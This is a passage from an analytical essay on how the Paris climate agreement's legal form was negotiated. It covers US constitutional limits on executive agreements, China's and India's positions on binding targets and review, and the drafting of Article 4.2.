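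The drafts pointed towards a treaty, because every version contained a treaty's final clauses. In the same month as the Geneva session, legal experts met informally at Mont Pelerin in Switzerland. Bodansky, who helped organise the meeting, reports that almost all of them agreed only a treaty would satisfy the Durban Platform, since COP decisions generally lack legal force. Legal experts at a second meeting, held at the University of Stockholm in May, reached similar conclusions.

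The experts at Mont Pelerin could not commit their governments, and Bodansky writes as a participant. But he says that nobody seriously challenged the consensus before Paris, and that the agreement's legal form was not a major issue at the conference. Governments proceeded as if they had decided to make a treaty, though they never formally did so.

India's position in Durban makes this surprising. According to Werksman, the large emerging economies cared most about avoiding duties that might hold back their development, and letting each country determine its own contribution largely met that concern. This probably mattered more than the lawyers' interpretation of "legal force", since India had known in 2011 that others read the phrase as requiring a treaty.

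The consensus covered only the agreement's legal form. The EU was still trying to make the targets binding, and even the rules around them were unsettled. When the chairs of the negotiations sorted the draft into parts in July 2015, they put the provisions on reporting and handling INDCs among those that governments had not yet assigned to either the treaty or a COP decision. This alarmed New Zealand.

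### Kerry and Hollande

The Financial Times published its interview with John Kerry on 11 November 2015, less than three weeks before the Paris conference opened. According to *France, US clash on legal status of future climate deal* (Hood, 2015), Kerry said that the agreement would not be a treaty and that there would be no "legally binding reduction targets like Kyoto". The newspaper's headline said the deal would not be "a legally binding treaty".

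President Hollande replied the next day, at a summit in Malta, that there would be no deal without a "binding accord". Laurent Fabius, the French foreign minister, who was to chair the Paris conference, called Kerry's remarks "unfortunate".

Werksman blames the headline, because he thinks Kerry was talking about the targets and not the agreement's legal form. This is only partly fair to the newspaper, since Hood quotes Kerry as rejecting the word "treaty" too. Even if Kerry meant the word only in its American sense, he went from the treaty to the targets without separating them. But the headline put "legally binding" in front of "treaty", which turned his remark into a false claim about international law.

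An unnamed American official was clearer that week, telling reporters that the United States supported "a partly legally-binding agreement" in which the rules on accountability and transparency would be binding but the emission targets would not.

Hollande's reply was also ambiguous, because a "binding accord" could mean a treaty, which the United States was ready to join, or an agreement with binding targets, which it was not. Earlier that week he had called for an "environmental security council" to verify and enforce whatever the conference agreed, so he may have wanted more than the legal form of a treaty. Fabius said the next day that the Paris conference would not discuss the idea. He was also more careful than Hollande about the agreement itself, saying that its legal status was open to discussion but some of its provisions had to have practical effect.

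Governments could agree on the words "legally binding" without agreeing on what would be binding. That same month Hollande and President Xi Jinping of China had jointly called for an "ambitious and legally binding" accord, although China rejected Kyoto-style targets for itself. In April 2014, a month after his government proposed keeping the targets outside the binding part, Groser said that New Zealand wanted "a binding international agreement on emissions", according to Scoop's *IPCC report shows need for global agreement on emissions*.

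Journalists also had trouble with the distinction. The day after Hollande's reply, RNZ reported that New Zealand wanted emissions cuts to be binding but the targets to be non-binding. But the duties in New Zealand's plan were to submit a target, report on it and update it.

France and the United States therefore disagreed less than their public statements suggested. Both expected the agreement to impose legal duties. They had not yet settled how strictly it could bind a country to its chosen target, which depended heavily on what President Obama could accept without seeking the Senate's consent.

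## What could a US president accept without the Senate?

Most countries have only one procedure for joining a treaty, and it usually involves parliament. The United States has several, which *Legal Options for U.S. Acceptance of a New Climate Change Agreement* (Bodansky, 2015) set out six months before the Paris conference. The president always performs the final act of joining, but the authority to do so can come from different sources.

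The best-known source of a president's authority to join an international agreement is the Senate, whose consent to an Article II treaty takes 67 votes if all 100 senators take part. The framers of the Constitution required such a large majority to prevent treaties that favoured one region of the country over another.

Both houses of Congress can instead approve an agreement by passing an ordinary law. The Senate passed the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) this way by 61 votes to 38, too few for an Article II treaty. Congress sometimes approves agreements in advance. For example, it has authorised the secretary of state to conclude postal treaties without sending them to Congress for a vote.

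An earlier treaty can also give the president this authority. Members of the Montreal Protocol, a treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, can tighten its limits without ratifying anything new. When the Senate consented to the protocol, it implicitly accepted these later changes.

Finally, presidents have some powers of their own, such as recognising foreign governments and communicating with them. It is unclear how far these powers extend, because courts have decided few cases. A president's legal position is stronger when Congress has shown some support. The Supreme Court upheld the 1981 agreement that ended the Iranian hostage crisis, largely because it inferred from related laws that Congress had left such settlements to the president. In 1953, a federal appeals court struck down an agreement with Canada on potatoes because it bypassed the procedure Congress had set for potato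 imports.

Between 1939 and 2013 the United States concluded about 17,300 executive agreements and about 1,100 Article II treaties, according to figures Wirth takes from Garcia's *International Law and Agreements* (2015). Executive agreements therefore made up about 94 per cent of the total.

This does not show that a president could join a climate treaty alone, because many executive agreements deal with routine matters. According to *International Agreements on Climate Change* (2010), a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress, the United States had generally joined significant environmental agreements as Article II treaties.

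A better precedent for Paris was the Minamata Convention, a 2013 global treaty on mercury pollution. Its members must limit the manufacture and trade of products that contain mercury, reduce mercury emissions and store the metal safely. The Obama administration joined in November 2013 without asking Congress, because it could carry out these duties under existing laws. Bodansky found no reaction to this in Congress. The United States had joined an air quality agreement with Canada in 1991 on the same reasoning, since the agreement's commitments followed American legislation from the year before.

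But these agreements required specific policies that US law already provided for. A national emissions target is different because a country's total emissions depend on much more than any one policy.

President Obama had good political reasons to want a route like Minamata's. Republicans controlled both houses of Congress in 2015, so winning approval from both would have been as hard as winning the Senate's consent. The Senate had recently failed to approve even a convention on the rights of disabled people modelled on American law.

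### The State Department's own review

Before American diplomats negotiate or conclude almost any international agreement, the secretary of state or a delegate must approve it under a procedure called Circular 175. In a legal memorandum, the officials seeking approval identify the constitutional and statutory authority for the agreement and any new laws or regulations the United States would need to carry it out. The procedure also provides for consulting Congress in appropriate cases.

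This internal review matters because, as Wirth explains, courts can examine an agreement only after the president has concluded it. By then other countries have acquired rights under it. Even if a court found that the president had lacked authority under US law, the agreement would still bind the United States internationally. The only exception is where the breach of a country's constitution was obvious to everyone. Bodansky thinks this exception would almost never apply, because the limits of the president's power are so uncertain.

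A court might never rule on the question. A private citizen would have to show a personal injury to sue, but a climate agreement would apply to governments, not directly to individuals. The Supreme Court has also made it hard for members of Congress to sue over their lost powers. In a case about NAFTA, an appeals court held that choosing between the Article II route and an ordinary law was a political question that judges could not settle. The Supreme Court took a less deferential view in a 2012 case about passports, so a challenge to Paris was not hopeless. In practice, the administration's own lawyers had to decide what was legal.

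The State Department's manual lists eight factors for choosing between routes when more than one is legal. They include how far the agreement commits the nation as a whole, whether Congress would have to pass a law to carry it out, how the United States has handled similar agreements, and which route Congress prefers. These factors guide the president's choice but do not legally restrict it.

### The Senate's expectation of 1992

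Senators had made their preference on climate targets clear when they approved the Convention. In 1992 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee asked President George H. W. Bush's administration how it would handle later protocols. The administration replied that it would expect to submit protocols to the Senate, but that the treatment of each would depend on its subject matter. It was more definite about a protocol with targets and timetables, saying "we would expect such a protocol to be submitted to the Senate". The committee stated the same expectation in its report.

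One senator worried that a president might avoid a new protocol by reinterpreting the Convention's non-binding aim as a duty. According to *1992 Senate Ratification UNFCC Rio Treaty*, the committee's chairman publicly assured the senator that any such change would come back to the Senate. Senators still remembered this in 2015, when the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works reprinted the full debate of October 1992 in the record of its hearing *Road to Paris* (2015).

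The 1992 statements did not legally bind Obama. The full Senate could have made its consent to the Convention conditional on a vote on any later targets, but it did not. Wirth argues that this left only a preference that one committee expressed in a report, and committee reports do not have the force of law.

Bodansky agrees that the statements were not binding but gives them more weight. He says they were relevant to how a president should use his discretion and counted in favour of submitting any agreement with binding emission limits to the Senate. This seems right, because both senators and the executive branch had expressed this expectation. The executive branch had done so while asking for senators' consent, and a later president who ignored the expectation would have made such assurances less credible in future.

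### The three-part test

No court or statute had defined what Obama could accept in a climate agreement. Werksman recounts that negotiators came to work with a test of three parts:

- The agreement had to fall within the president's general constitutional powers over foreign policy.
- It could not impose international obligations beyond those needed to implement the Convention, which the Senate had already approved.
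- The executive branch had to be able to carry it out with powers that Congress had already granted in existing laws.

The test was stricter than US law as Wirth describes it. He says an executive agreement needs authority from at least one of three sources: a statute, an Article II treaty or the president's own powers. The negotiators' test required all three. Werksman says that nobody could claim to fully understand the limits, and that the administration wanted a "comfortable legal buffer".

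The next table applies the test to four kinds of duty that governments might have put into the Paris Agreement. It largely follows Bodansky's analysis, which he wrote before the text was settled.

| Duty | What a president could probably accept alone | What would probably need approval from Congress or the Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Submitting a target, reporting on progress, common accounting rules, international review | Nothing |
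| Domestic measures | A general duty to have climate policies | A duty to implement the whole target through domestic law |
| Finance | Repeating the Convention's existing duty; reporting on money provided | A new binding duty to pay |
| Emissions | A non-binding cut of 26–28 per cent | A binding cut of 26–28 per cent |

The president could clearly accept reporting requirements without the Senate. Telling other governments about American emissions and plans is part of the president's power to communicate with them. The Convention already required its members to publish emissions inventories and report on their policies, and it authorised the COP to review what they did. None of this needed a new American law. Bodansky thought the agreement could also specify what a target had to contain, such as an overall emissions figure, as long as it did not oblige countries to implement or achieve the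 target.

A duty to adopt domestic measures was harder to judge, because the answer depended on how closely the text tied the measures to the target. The Convention already obliged the United States to have programmes for limiting emissions, so a general duty added little. But Congress had never enacted the American target, an overall cut of 26–28 per cent below 2005 levels by 2025. If the president promised to implement that target through domestic law, he would be committing internationally to something that US law did not contain. Bodansky therefore thought this duty arguably needed approval too, although it would have been only an obligation of conduct. If the American NDC had instead listed regulations that existing laws already supported, a president could in principle have promised to implement them.

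On finance, the obstacle was Congress's constitutional control over spending. Developed countries already had a binding duty under the Convention to help developing countries pay for climate action, but it was collective and named no amount. The Bush administration had told the Senate in 1992 that Congress would have to vote money for this from time to time. A new duty to pay would have gone further. Kerry said in Paris that making finance legally binding would be "a killer for the agreement", according to press coverage cited in *United States Joins Consensus on Paris Climate Agreement* (2016). Article 9.1 of the final text says that developed countries "shall" provide finance, but "in continuation of their existing obligations under the Convention". This wording allowed Obama to argue that he had accepted no new financial duty.

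### Could existing law support a binding cut?

A binding cut of 26–28 per cent was the hardest duty to justify under the test. It went beyond the Convention, whose aim for emissions was non-binding, and it was what senators had asked to vote on. It was less clear whether existing statutes could deliver the cut, mainly because of the Supreme Court case *Massachusetts v. EPA*.

In 2003 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) refused to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars and trucks. Twelve states sued, along with several cities and campaign groups. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution, gave the agency authority to regulate these gases. The Court also required the EPA to consider whether the gases endangered public health or welfare. If the agency found that they did, it would have to regulate emissions from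 vehicles.

Obama's EPA used this authority to set stricter standards for vehicles. In August 2015 it adopted the Clean Power Plan, which was meant to cut power stations' emissions to 32 per cent below 2005 levels by 2030. The government also planned to use existing laws to regulate methane from landfills and oil and gas production, and to tighten energy standards for buildings and appliances, according to the Congressional Research Service's *President Obama Pledges Greenhouse Gas Reduction Targets* (2015). President Clinton had no comparable programme when his government negotiated the Kyoto Protocol in 1997.

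*Massachusetts v. EPA* therefore made it easier for Obama to join an agreement. He could argue that greenhouse gases cross borders, so regulating them at home required negotiating with other countries. Congress had found in the Global Climate Protection Act of 1987 that the problem would require vigorous international cooperation.

But these laws worked on one sector or one pollutant at a time. If the economy grew faster than expected and people drove much more, national emissions could exceed the target even though every new car met its emission standard and every company obeyed the law. If the target were binding, the United States would then be in breach, and the president might have no power to order further cuts. Werksman says that negotiators saw this as the central problem. Obama could not bind the country to its target unless he was fully confident of reaching it without further help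 from Congress.

He could not have been confident that existing powers were enough, because experts disagreed. Wirth cites two studies from June 2015. The World Resources Institute, an environmental research organisation, concluded that the US could meet the target without new laws from Congress. C2ES, which had published Bodansky's analysis the month before, found that the country would still fall short. The institute's estimate relied partly on action by individual states, which a president cannot order.

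Some lawyers saw a way around the problem in section 115 of the Clean Air Act, which deals with pollution that harms other countries. They argued that this section allowed the EPA to give each state an emissions budget. Bodansky noted that nobody had tested this theory in court.

### The letter to Senator Corker and the word "protocol"

On 19 October 2015, six weeks before the Paris conference, Julia Frifield, the State Department's head of legislative affairs, wrote to Bob Corker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. She said the government did not intend the American target to be an obligation under international law, and thought the agreement should treat all countries' targets the same way. In a passage that Wirth quotes, she added that the United States was therefore not asking any country to accept a binding emission target.

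Frifield did not say that the whole agreement would be non-binding. The law professor Marty Lederman relied on this distinction after the conference, explaining that the constitutional question was whether any particular provision imposed a duty of the kind that needed approval from the Senate or Congress, rather than whether the agreement as a whole was binding (Lederman, in *The constitutionally critical, last-minute correction to the Paris climate change accord*). The letter also limited what American negotiators could do in Paris. Kerry cited promises made to Congress when explaining why he had insisted on "should" in Article 4.4.

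American negotiators were just as careful about the agreement's name. According to Wirth, governments widely understood even before the 2009 Copenhagen conference that calling it a "protocol" would complicate American participation. The United States proposed an "implementing agreement" in 2009 and was referring to the "Paris agreement" by September 2014.

Calling the deal an "agreement" rather than a "protocol" made no legal difference, and Werksman attributes the choice to American constitutional and political sensitivities. The new name did not take the deal outside the Byrd-Hagel resolution, which senators had written to cover any protocol "or other agreement". The benefit was political, because the Bush administration had used the word "protocol" in its 1992 assurance and the word reminded people of Kyoto.

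Wirth thinks that avoiding the word "protocol" left the Paris Agreement's relationship to the Convention unclear, because the Convention has rules for protocols and amendments but not for a separate agreement linked to it. He also notes that the Paris Agreement never mentions the Kyoto Protocol. Werksman is less troubled, because the Paris text met the Convention's six-month rule for protocols.

### Was the limit law or politics?

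The day after Frifield's letter, Todd Stern testified before a Senate subcommittee. The Republican chairman, John Barrasso, called the administration's plan "a calculated end run around Congress". According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *2015 Paris International Climate Negotiations* (2019), he said that any agreement committing the United States to targets or timetables had to go to the Senate. When Barrasso asked whether the administration would submit the Paris Agreement, Stern would not say. The answer would depend on what the agreement contained, on existing US law and other authority, and on past practice.

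Other members of Congress introduced resolutions demanding that Obama submit the agreement. Under one of them, Congress would also have refused money for the Green Climate Fund until he did so. Obama had pledged $3 billion to the fund, which helps developing countries with climate projects.

The critics had a strong case that binding targets required a Senate vote, because the 1992 exchange supported them. They had a harder time showing that the law required a vote on an agreement without such targets, especially after Congress had raised no complaint about the Minamata Convention. They could still reasonably argue that Obama ought to seek approval. Two of the State Department's own factors, the importance of the commitments to the nation and the preference of Congress, supported doing so, though the factors left the decision to him.

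Wirth made nearly the opposite complaint, that the administration had conceded too much. Before the conference, he argued in *The International and Domestic Law of Climate Change* (2015) that the Clean Air Act and other laws could support an executive agreement with binding emission cuts. After the conference, he wrote that the administration might have acted from "an excess of caution". He noted that the American pledge cited existing legal authority for the policies behind it, so the target did not depend on new legislation. He also thought that the Paris Agreement met the Senate's 1997 demand for commitments from developing countries.

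In Wirth's view, this caution made the American promise easy to abandon, because a new president could drop a non-binding target just by announcing it, without breaking international law. If the administration had hoped its restraint would make Congress more willing to provide climate finance, the resolution on the Green Climate Fund suggested that this had not worked.

Wirth's argument works better for individual policies than for the national target. The United States could probably have made a binding promise to keep certain vehicle standards, much as it had promised to control mercury. But Wirth acknowledges "no obvious legal authority" for imposing a Kyoto-style target across all sectors of the economy. He also says that the American pledge may have been close to the most that existing laws could achieve, which would have left little room for anything to go wrong.

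Barrasso asked Stern what would happen to the American target if the courts rejected the Clean Power Plan. Stern replied that the plan was solidly grounded in law and declined to speculate. On 9 February 2016, less than two months after the Paris conference, the Supreme Court suspended the plan while legal challenges continued. Wirth argued that the EPA would still have authority over power stations even if the Court rejected parts of the plan. In 2022, the Court ruled in *West Virginia v. EPA* that the Clean Air Act did not authorise the plan's central method, shifting electricity generation from coal to cleaner sources. A president who had made the target binding in 2015 would have been relying on a power that the Court later said the EPA did not have.

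A binding target would also have been less durable than Wirth's criticism suggests. Bodansky points out that a president can in practice withdraw from an agreement however the United States joined it. With a binding target, a later president would have had to withdraw formally instead of just ignoring the number, but could still have withdrawn. Bodansky adds that the withdrawal clause strengthened the case for joining by executive agreement, because the president would constrain his successors less. Obama therefore faced a trade-off between making it easier to join alone and committing the country more firmly.

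*Executive Agreements Plus* (Bodansky and Spiro, 2016) questioned the categories used in this debate. On the usual view, an agreement that neither the Senate nor Congress has approved must rest on the president's independent constitutional powers. Bodansky had already described a middle category in 2015, for agreements that Congress has not expressly authorized but that support a policy it has adopted and need no new law. One example is a 1994 agreement with other countries to ban smoking on international flights, which extended a policy the United States already applied under its own law.

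This category suits the Paris Agreement well because it explains why Obama's authority was strong for duties that matched existing American law and weakened as duties went beyond it. His authority to accept a binding national target would have been weak, since no statute contained one. Wirth (2021), in *Executive Agreements Relying on Implied Statutory Authority*, objected that Bodansky and Spiro's claims about the Obama administration's approach were sweeping and should be tested against earlier practice and court decisions. But he too believed that existing statutes could support an executive agreement without express permission from Congress. So he disagreed with them more about how to describe the practice than about whether Obama could join Paris.

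Law and politics both limited what Obama could accept. Accepting a binding national target without the Senate was legally risky, though not clearly forbidden, while accepting procedural duties was fairly safe. How much legal risk to take was a political choice. Obama faced a hostile Congress that controlled the money for climate finance, and his negotiators did not want to test the limits of his power on an agreement with nearly two hundred countries.

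Politics also limited what the United States could accept. Werksman says that it could not accept a stricter legal standard than developing countries did, particularly China. Even if every American lawyer had agreed with Wirth, Obama would have needed China to accept a binding target as well. Non-binding targets avoided this problem as well as the Senate vote, because China and India did not want their own pledges to be binding either, as E&E News' *Europeans, Republicans pounce on 'legally binding' Paris remarks* reported before the conference.

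## What were China and India protecting?

China and India often acted together in the climate talks, but their main worries differed. They coordinated with Brazil and South Africa in the BASIC group, and both belonged to the Like-Minded Developing Countries (LMDC), a larger group that defended strong differentiation. Accounts of the talks tend to merge three objections: to a legal duty to limit emissions, to outside inspection of a country's emissions and policies, and to the same treatment as rich countries. India worried most about the legal duty, while inspection was a bigger problem for China. Neither would accept the same treatment as rich countries.

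### India's case for room to grow

India wanted space for basic development and an end to poverty. Hundreds of millions of Indians still had no electricity when governments met in Durban in 2011. Jayanthi Natarajan, India's environment minister, said there that she represented 1.2 billion people with an average carbon footprint of 1.7 tonnes, and asked whether India's aims were unreasonable (Natarajan, 2011). The Centre for Science and Environment, a Delhi research group, published her remarks as *Indian environment minister Jayanthi Natarajan gives hard hitting speech, receives standing ovation*.

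A Kyoto-style target would have been especially awkward for India, because Kyoto based its limits on past emissions, which favours countries that already emit a lot. India could have doubled its emissions per person by giving people electricity, transport and industrial jobs, and still emitted less per person than most rich countries. A limit based on its past emissions would have made that growth a breach of international law.

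In an April 2012 submission, India also argued that developed countries' history of weak action and poor leadership had caused the gap between the world's pledges and temperature goals (UNFCCC, *Views on a workplan for the Ad Hoc Working Group*, 2012).

India was still willing to act. It had already said it would cut its emissions per unit of economic output by 20–25 per cent between 2005 and 2020. Its prime minister, Manmohan Singh, had also promised that its emissions per person would never exceed the average in developed countries, although that left room for a very large increase. Natarajan argued that governments should not confuse legally binding arrangements with ambition.

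India's parliament does not have to approve treaties, but ministers had to defend their positions there. After Durban, the opposition leader Arun Jaitley warned that a legal duty to cut emissions would slow economic growth. Natarajan replied that there was "no question of signing a legally binding agreement at this point of our development", according to OTV's *India oppose binding pact on emission cuts*.

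### Why India held out longest in Durban

Todd Stern recalled in Climate One's *Going to Paris* (2014) that basically every country except India was ready to accept a mandate with only two options, a protocol or another legal instrument. Rajamani also describes India as the only country still firmly opposed to a binding instrument in the final hours. China spoke up for India but was more flexible itself. Eco-Business' *US, China may clash on climate pact loophole* reports that China had talked in Durban about accepting mandatory targets after 2020 under certain conditions. India would consider a deal only if negotiations began after 2015, according to Dialogue Earth.

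The difference probably reflects how far each country had developed. Unlike India, China could foresee a time when its emissions would stop rising, because it was richer and emitted far more per person.

India's worry about signing a "blank cheque" covered more than emissions. *Jayanthi Natarajan's statement in Durban* asked whether a new treaty would bind countries only on cutting emissions or also on finance and technology, and whether it would bind developed and developing countries in the same way. She also asked how it would treat patents on clean technology, and whether it would stop countries from acting unilaterally, for example by restricting imports in the name of the climate. She could not get answers because governments had not yet started to negotiate the contents. India could limit the risk by keeping a weaker legal form available.

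The compromise wording, "an agreed outcome with legal force", allowed India to argue for an outcome that was only partly binding. In its 2012 submission, India said such an outcome could consist of new institutions and a collection of COP decisions, some binding and some merely aspirational. India wanted governments to settle the contents first and the legal form last. The Independent reported that all 27 EU member states, by contrast, took the words to mean "legally binding".

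But India did not object to treaties in general. Its submission said the new arrangements could take the form of a protocol if they met its conditions, which included a system much like Kyoto's for developed countries. Developing countries would choose their own targets and face no punishment for missing them, even if the targets appeared in an international document. India denied that the mandate's phrase "applicable to all Parties" weakened differentiation. It wrote, "Universality of application does not translate into uniformity of application", and pointed out that the Convention and Kyoto also applied to all their members while giving them different duties.

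### Why its position softened

By 2015 India was ready to accept a treaty. Rajamani gives three reasons for the general softening of positions on legal form:

- Vulnerable countries had built up political momentum behind a binding agreement.
- The idea that each country would determine its own contribution had reassured governments worried about their sovereignty.
- Negotiators had separated the legal form of the agreement from the legal character of the contributions, so a binding treaty no longer implied binding targets.

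The pressure from vulnerable countries was awkward for India because those countries were developing too, so India could not easily present a weak agreement as the choice of the world's poor. Raman reports that Grenada, speaking for the small island states in Durban, had answered the argument about development by saying that if "they develop we die".

Still, the other two reasons probably mattered more, because they gave India much of what it had asked for in 2012. India had changed its position, but the plan for the agreement had changed at least as much to suit India. The table below compares some of India's requests with the result.

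| What India asked for in 2012 | What governments agreed in Paris |
|---|---|
| Binding, absolute emission cuts for developed countries | A recommendation that developed countries have absolute targets |
| Developing countries choose their own targets | All countries choose their own targets |
| No punishment for developing countries that miss their targets | No punishment for any country that misses its target |
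| Compliance rules with consequences for developed countries and incentives for the rest | One non-punitive compliance committee for all |
| Specific commitments on finance from developed countries | The Convention's existing duty, with no amount in the treaty |

India therefore got most of the freedom it wanted for itself, but not the duties it wanted for rich countries. Raman and Chiew's *The Paris Agreement and the last-minute 'technical corrections'* reports that India's environment minister in Paris, Prakash Javadekar, was happy that the agreement recognised India's development needs and differentiated between countries throughout, but complained that developed countries' actions were far below their historical responsibilities and fair shares.

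### China and the fear of inspection

China's submission of April 2012 was much shorter and less specific than India's. In it, China called on governments to respect each other's sovereignty, national circumstances and hopes for development. It insisted that the talks were "by no means to renegotiate or rewrite the Convention", which divided countries into groups with different duties. China wanted developed countries to make ambitious cuts, accept binding targets in a second Kyoto round, and pay for action elsewhere. It said they were responsible for their high current emissions per person as well as their past emissions. China did not say what legal duties it might accept itself.

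China and India had resisted inspection most clearly in Copenhagen in 2009. Ramesh (2009), then India's environment minister, gave the country's parliament an unusually detailed account of the bargaining in *'There Has Been A Shift'*. The United States wanted other countries to be able to check what developing countries did about their emissions, and it proposed the words "scrutiny", "review" and "verification". China, India, Brazil and South Africa resisted all three for almost 36 hours. They then rejected "assessment", while the other side considered "dialogue" and "discussion" too weak. The two sides settled on "international consultations and analysis", under guidelines that would respect national sovereignty.

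Ramesh said that the demand was really aimed at China. China produced 23 per cent of the world's greenhouse gases, and other governments wanted to be sure its figures were credible. He said no government had ever questioned India's data. He had a motive for saying so, because he had told parliament that India would agree only to provide information, and he now had to defend a larger concession. But later evidence supports him. In 2015 the Congressional Research Service's *New Climate Change Joint Announcement by China and the United States* still described China as resisting transparency rules comparable to those for rich countries.

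Ramesh was fairly relaxed about inspection of India. He compared the new consultations to India's annual consultations with the International Monetary Fund, which had not reduced its sovereignty. He also thought a country with good data had little to fear from outside analysis. India published the carbon dioxide emissions of every power station. He recalled that a US report from around 1990 had estimated methane emissions from India's flooded rice fields at 38 million tonnes a year. Indian scientists then measured the emissions and found between 2 and 6 million tonnes, and the accepted international figure became 4 million.

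Even so, he did not want foreign inspectors going around the country, and he could see why a government would refuse consultations on its nuclear power stations. So India objected to inspection partly because of what the inspectors would look at and what they could do with their findings.

### The two statements with the United States

In February 2014 an interviewer asked Stern whether China supported a legally binding treaty. He said he had been about to answer yes until he heard the words "legally binding". He thought that China accepted the idea of an agreement that included everyone, but that many details were still unsettled.

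Nine months later, on 12 November 2014, President Obama and President Xi Jinping announced their countries' targets together in Beijing. According to the copy of the announcement held by the Folketing, Denmark's parliament, the United States gave its target as a 26–28 per cent cut in emissions and said it would make best efforts to reach 28 per cent. China said it intended to peak its carbon dioxide emissions around 2030 and to make best efforts to peak earlier. It also planned to get about 20 per cent of its energy from non-fossil sources by 2030.

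Naming a peak year was a significant change for China, even though it had not promised a cut by any date or said how high its emissions would be at the peak. In Copenhagen, developing countries had kept a peak year for their own emissions out of the Accord, and Ramesh had counted this as a success. China evidently found it easier to choose a date itself, after studying its own economy, than to accept one from other governments.

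The announcement also contained a new formula on differentiation. The presidents wanted the Paris agreement to reflect the old principle of common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities, with the added words "in light of different national circumstances". This let China point to the principle and the United States to the added words, since a country that had been poor in 1992 might not stay poor.

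Obama and Xi went further in Washington on 25 September 2015. In their *U.S.-China Joint Presidential Statement on Climate Change* (2015), reproduced by the USC US-China Institute, China said it would lower its carbon dioxide emissions per unit of economic output by 60–65 per cent between 2005 and 2030. Like its Copenhagen pledge, this left room for growth. If the economy became four times as large and emissions per unit fell by 60 per cent, total emissions would still rise by 60 per cent (4 × 0.4 = 1.6).

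The passages about rules mattered more for the treaty. The presidents said that differentiation should appear "in relevant elements of the agreement in an appropriate manner". Negotiators could therefore group countries differently for emissions, finance and reporting, instead of dividing them into two fixed groups for the whole treaty. On transparency, the presidents supported "reporting and review of action and support", with flexibility for developing countries that needed it in light of their capacities.

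China had refused the word "review" in 2009, so accepting it here was a real concession. But the statement did not commit China to the same rules as the United States, and the phrase "in an appropriate manner" left much open to dispute. The flexibility was narrower than a general exemption because it covered only developing countries that needed it. Obama and Xi reaffirmed both earlier texts in *Joint Statement by President Obama and President Xi Jinping of China* when the Paris conference opened on 30 November.

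### The wording that reassured them

Much of this language reappears in the Paris Agreement. Countries determine their own contributions, which answered the objection to limits imposed from outside. The 2014 formula on national circumstances appears in Article 2.2, on implementing the Agreement, and in Article 4.3, on how each NDC should reflect a country's highest possible ambition.

The treaty still mentions developed and developing countries, but it does not define either term or use the Convention's lists. Werksman thinks this leaves outdated categories behind, although he notes a strong political expectation that the countries on the old lists will keep taking the lead. The treaty's distinctions between countries also vary by subject, as the presidents had suggested. For example, developed countries "shall" report on the financial support they provide, while other countries that provide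 support "should" do so.

Article 13 sets out the transparency system. Under Article 13.3, governments must implement it in a "facilitative, non-intrusive, non-punitive manner, respectful of national sovereignty", and avoid placing an undue burden on countries. The promise to respect sovereignty goes back to the Copenhagen compromise, and India had asked in 2012 for a guarantee against punishment. Article 13.2 gives flexibility to developing countries that need it in the light of their capacities, in almost the same words Obama and Xi had agreed on in September.

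Until the final hours in Paris, China argued unsuccessfully for the title "Paris Agreement Under the Framework Convention on Climate Change", Rajamani reports. The extra words would not have created any duties, but India had argued in 2012 that an agreement "under the Convention" carried with it all the Convention's principles, including equity and differentiation, even where its own text did not repeat them.

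Other governments did not agree to the longer title. Instead, they used the phrase in the COP decision that adopted the treaty, and wrote in Article 2 that the Agreement enhances "the implementation of the Convention". Rajamani thinks the phrase's history and its frequent use in the Agreement suggest that the Convention's principles apply. If so, China still got most of the legal value of the longer title.

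### What they accepted in return

Under the system agreed in Cancun, developed countries went through "international assessment and review", while developing countries had the gentler "international consultation and analysis". Paris created a single framework for both. Each country must submit an emissions inventory and data on its progress, and let technical experts review them under Article 13.11. It must then take part in a "facilitative, multilateral consideration of progress", in which other governments can discuss how it is implementing and achieving its NDC.

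These duties bind China and India just as they bind the United States. Rajamani places them among the treaty's most strictly binding obligations, partly because they contain no qualifying phrase such as "as appropriate". Article 13.3 limits how reviewers behave and what consequences their findings can have, but it does not let a country refuse to report or to undergo review.

China and India also gained from transparency. Both had long complained that rich countries broke their promises on money and technology. The new system also requires developed countries to report on the support they give, and experts review that information. But developing countries had wanted finance and adaptation to have the same legal weight as emissions, and most of the provisions on those subjects ended up legally weaker.

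### Which objection led to non-binding targets?

China and India eventually accepted binding duties to report and undergo review, once they were assured that the process would respect their sovereignty and not punish them. Their objection to inspection therefore cannot explain why the agreement's procedures are binding and its targets are not.

China and India never dropped their objection to a legal limit on their own emissions. They opposed any duty to achieve an NDC, and the Paris Agreement does not include one. But they objected to binding limits only for developing countries. In their 2012 submissions, both governments wanted binding targets for developed countries, and India wanted those countries to face consequences for missing them. If China and India had designed the agreement themselves, it would have been closer to Kyoto than to Paris.

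The objection to equal treatment could not be reconciled with American demands. The LMDC's spokesman called differentiation a "super-redline", but the United States would not accept a stricter legal standard than China's. Making everyone's targets non-binding let the two sides keep disagreeing about who owed more. Rich countries could still promise larger cuts, and poorer ones slower growth in emissions, without any country having a heavier legal duty to deliver than the others.

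China could praise the Agreement's legal force without accepting a legal limit on its emissions. Raman and Chiew record that after governments adopted the Agreement, China's chief negotiator, Xie Zhenhua, welcomed it as fair, ambitious and effective, "with legally binding force".

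## How was the core duty on national targets drafted?

The Paris Agreement's core duty on national targets is in Article 4.2, which is 32 words long in English. Three days before governments adopted the treaty, negotiators had not settled the provision's main verbs. The European Union wanted to be able to call NDCs legally binding, while the United States needed a duty that President Obama could accept without Senate approval. Each got part of what it wanted, and lawyers still disagree about how much the provision requires.

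### The verbs on offer

Negotiators considered three main options: requiring a country to achieve its NDC, to implement it, or to pursue domestic measures with the aim of achieving it.

Suppose a country's NDC promises to cut emissions by 40 per cent and lists ten policies for doing so. If the country had to achieve its NDC, a cut of only 39 per cent would put it in breach. If it had to implement the NDC, it would have to carry out all ten policies, but would then comply even with a 39 per cent cut. If it only had to pursue measures with the aim of achieving the NDC, it could abandon three of the policies and try something else.

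Before Paris, the EU, the small island states and others argued that countries should have to implement their NDCs, achieve them, or both. Rajamani reports that the United States, China and India strenuously opposed this. According to Bodansky, a duty to "achieve" NDCs was never possible, because it would have given them the same legal status as Kyoto's targets, which all three countries had already rejected. He says the EU therefore pressed for the weaker verb "implement", and he names only the United States as refusing it.

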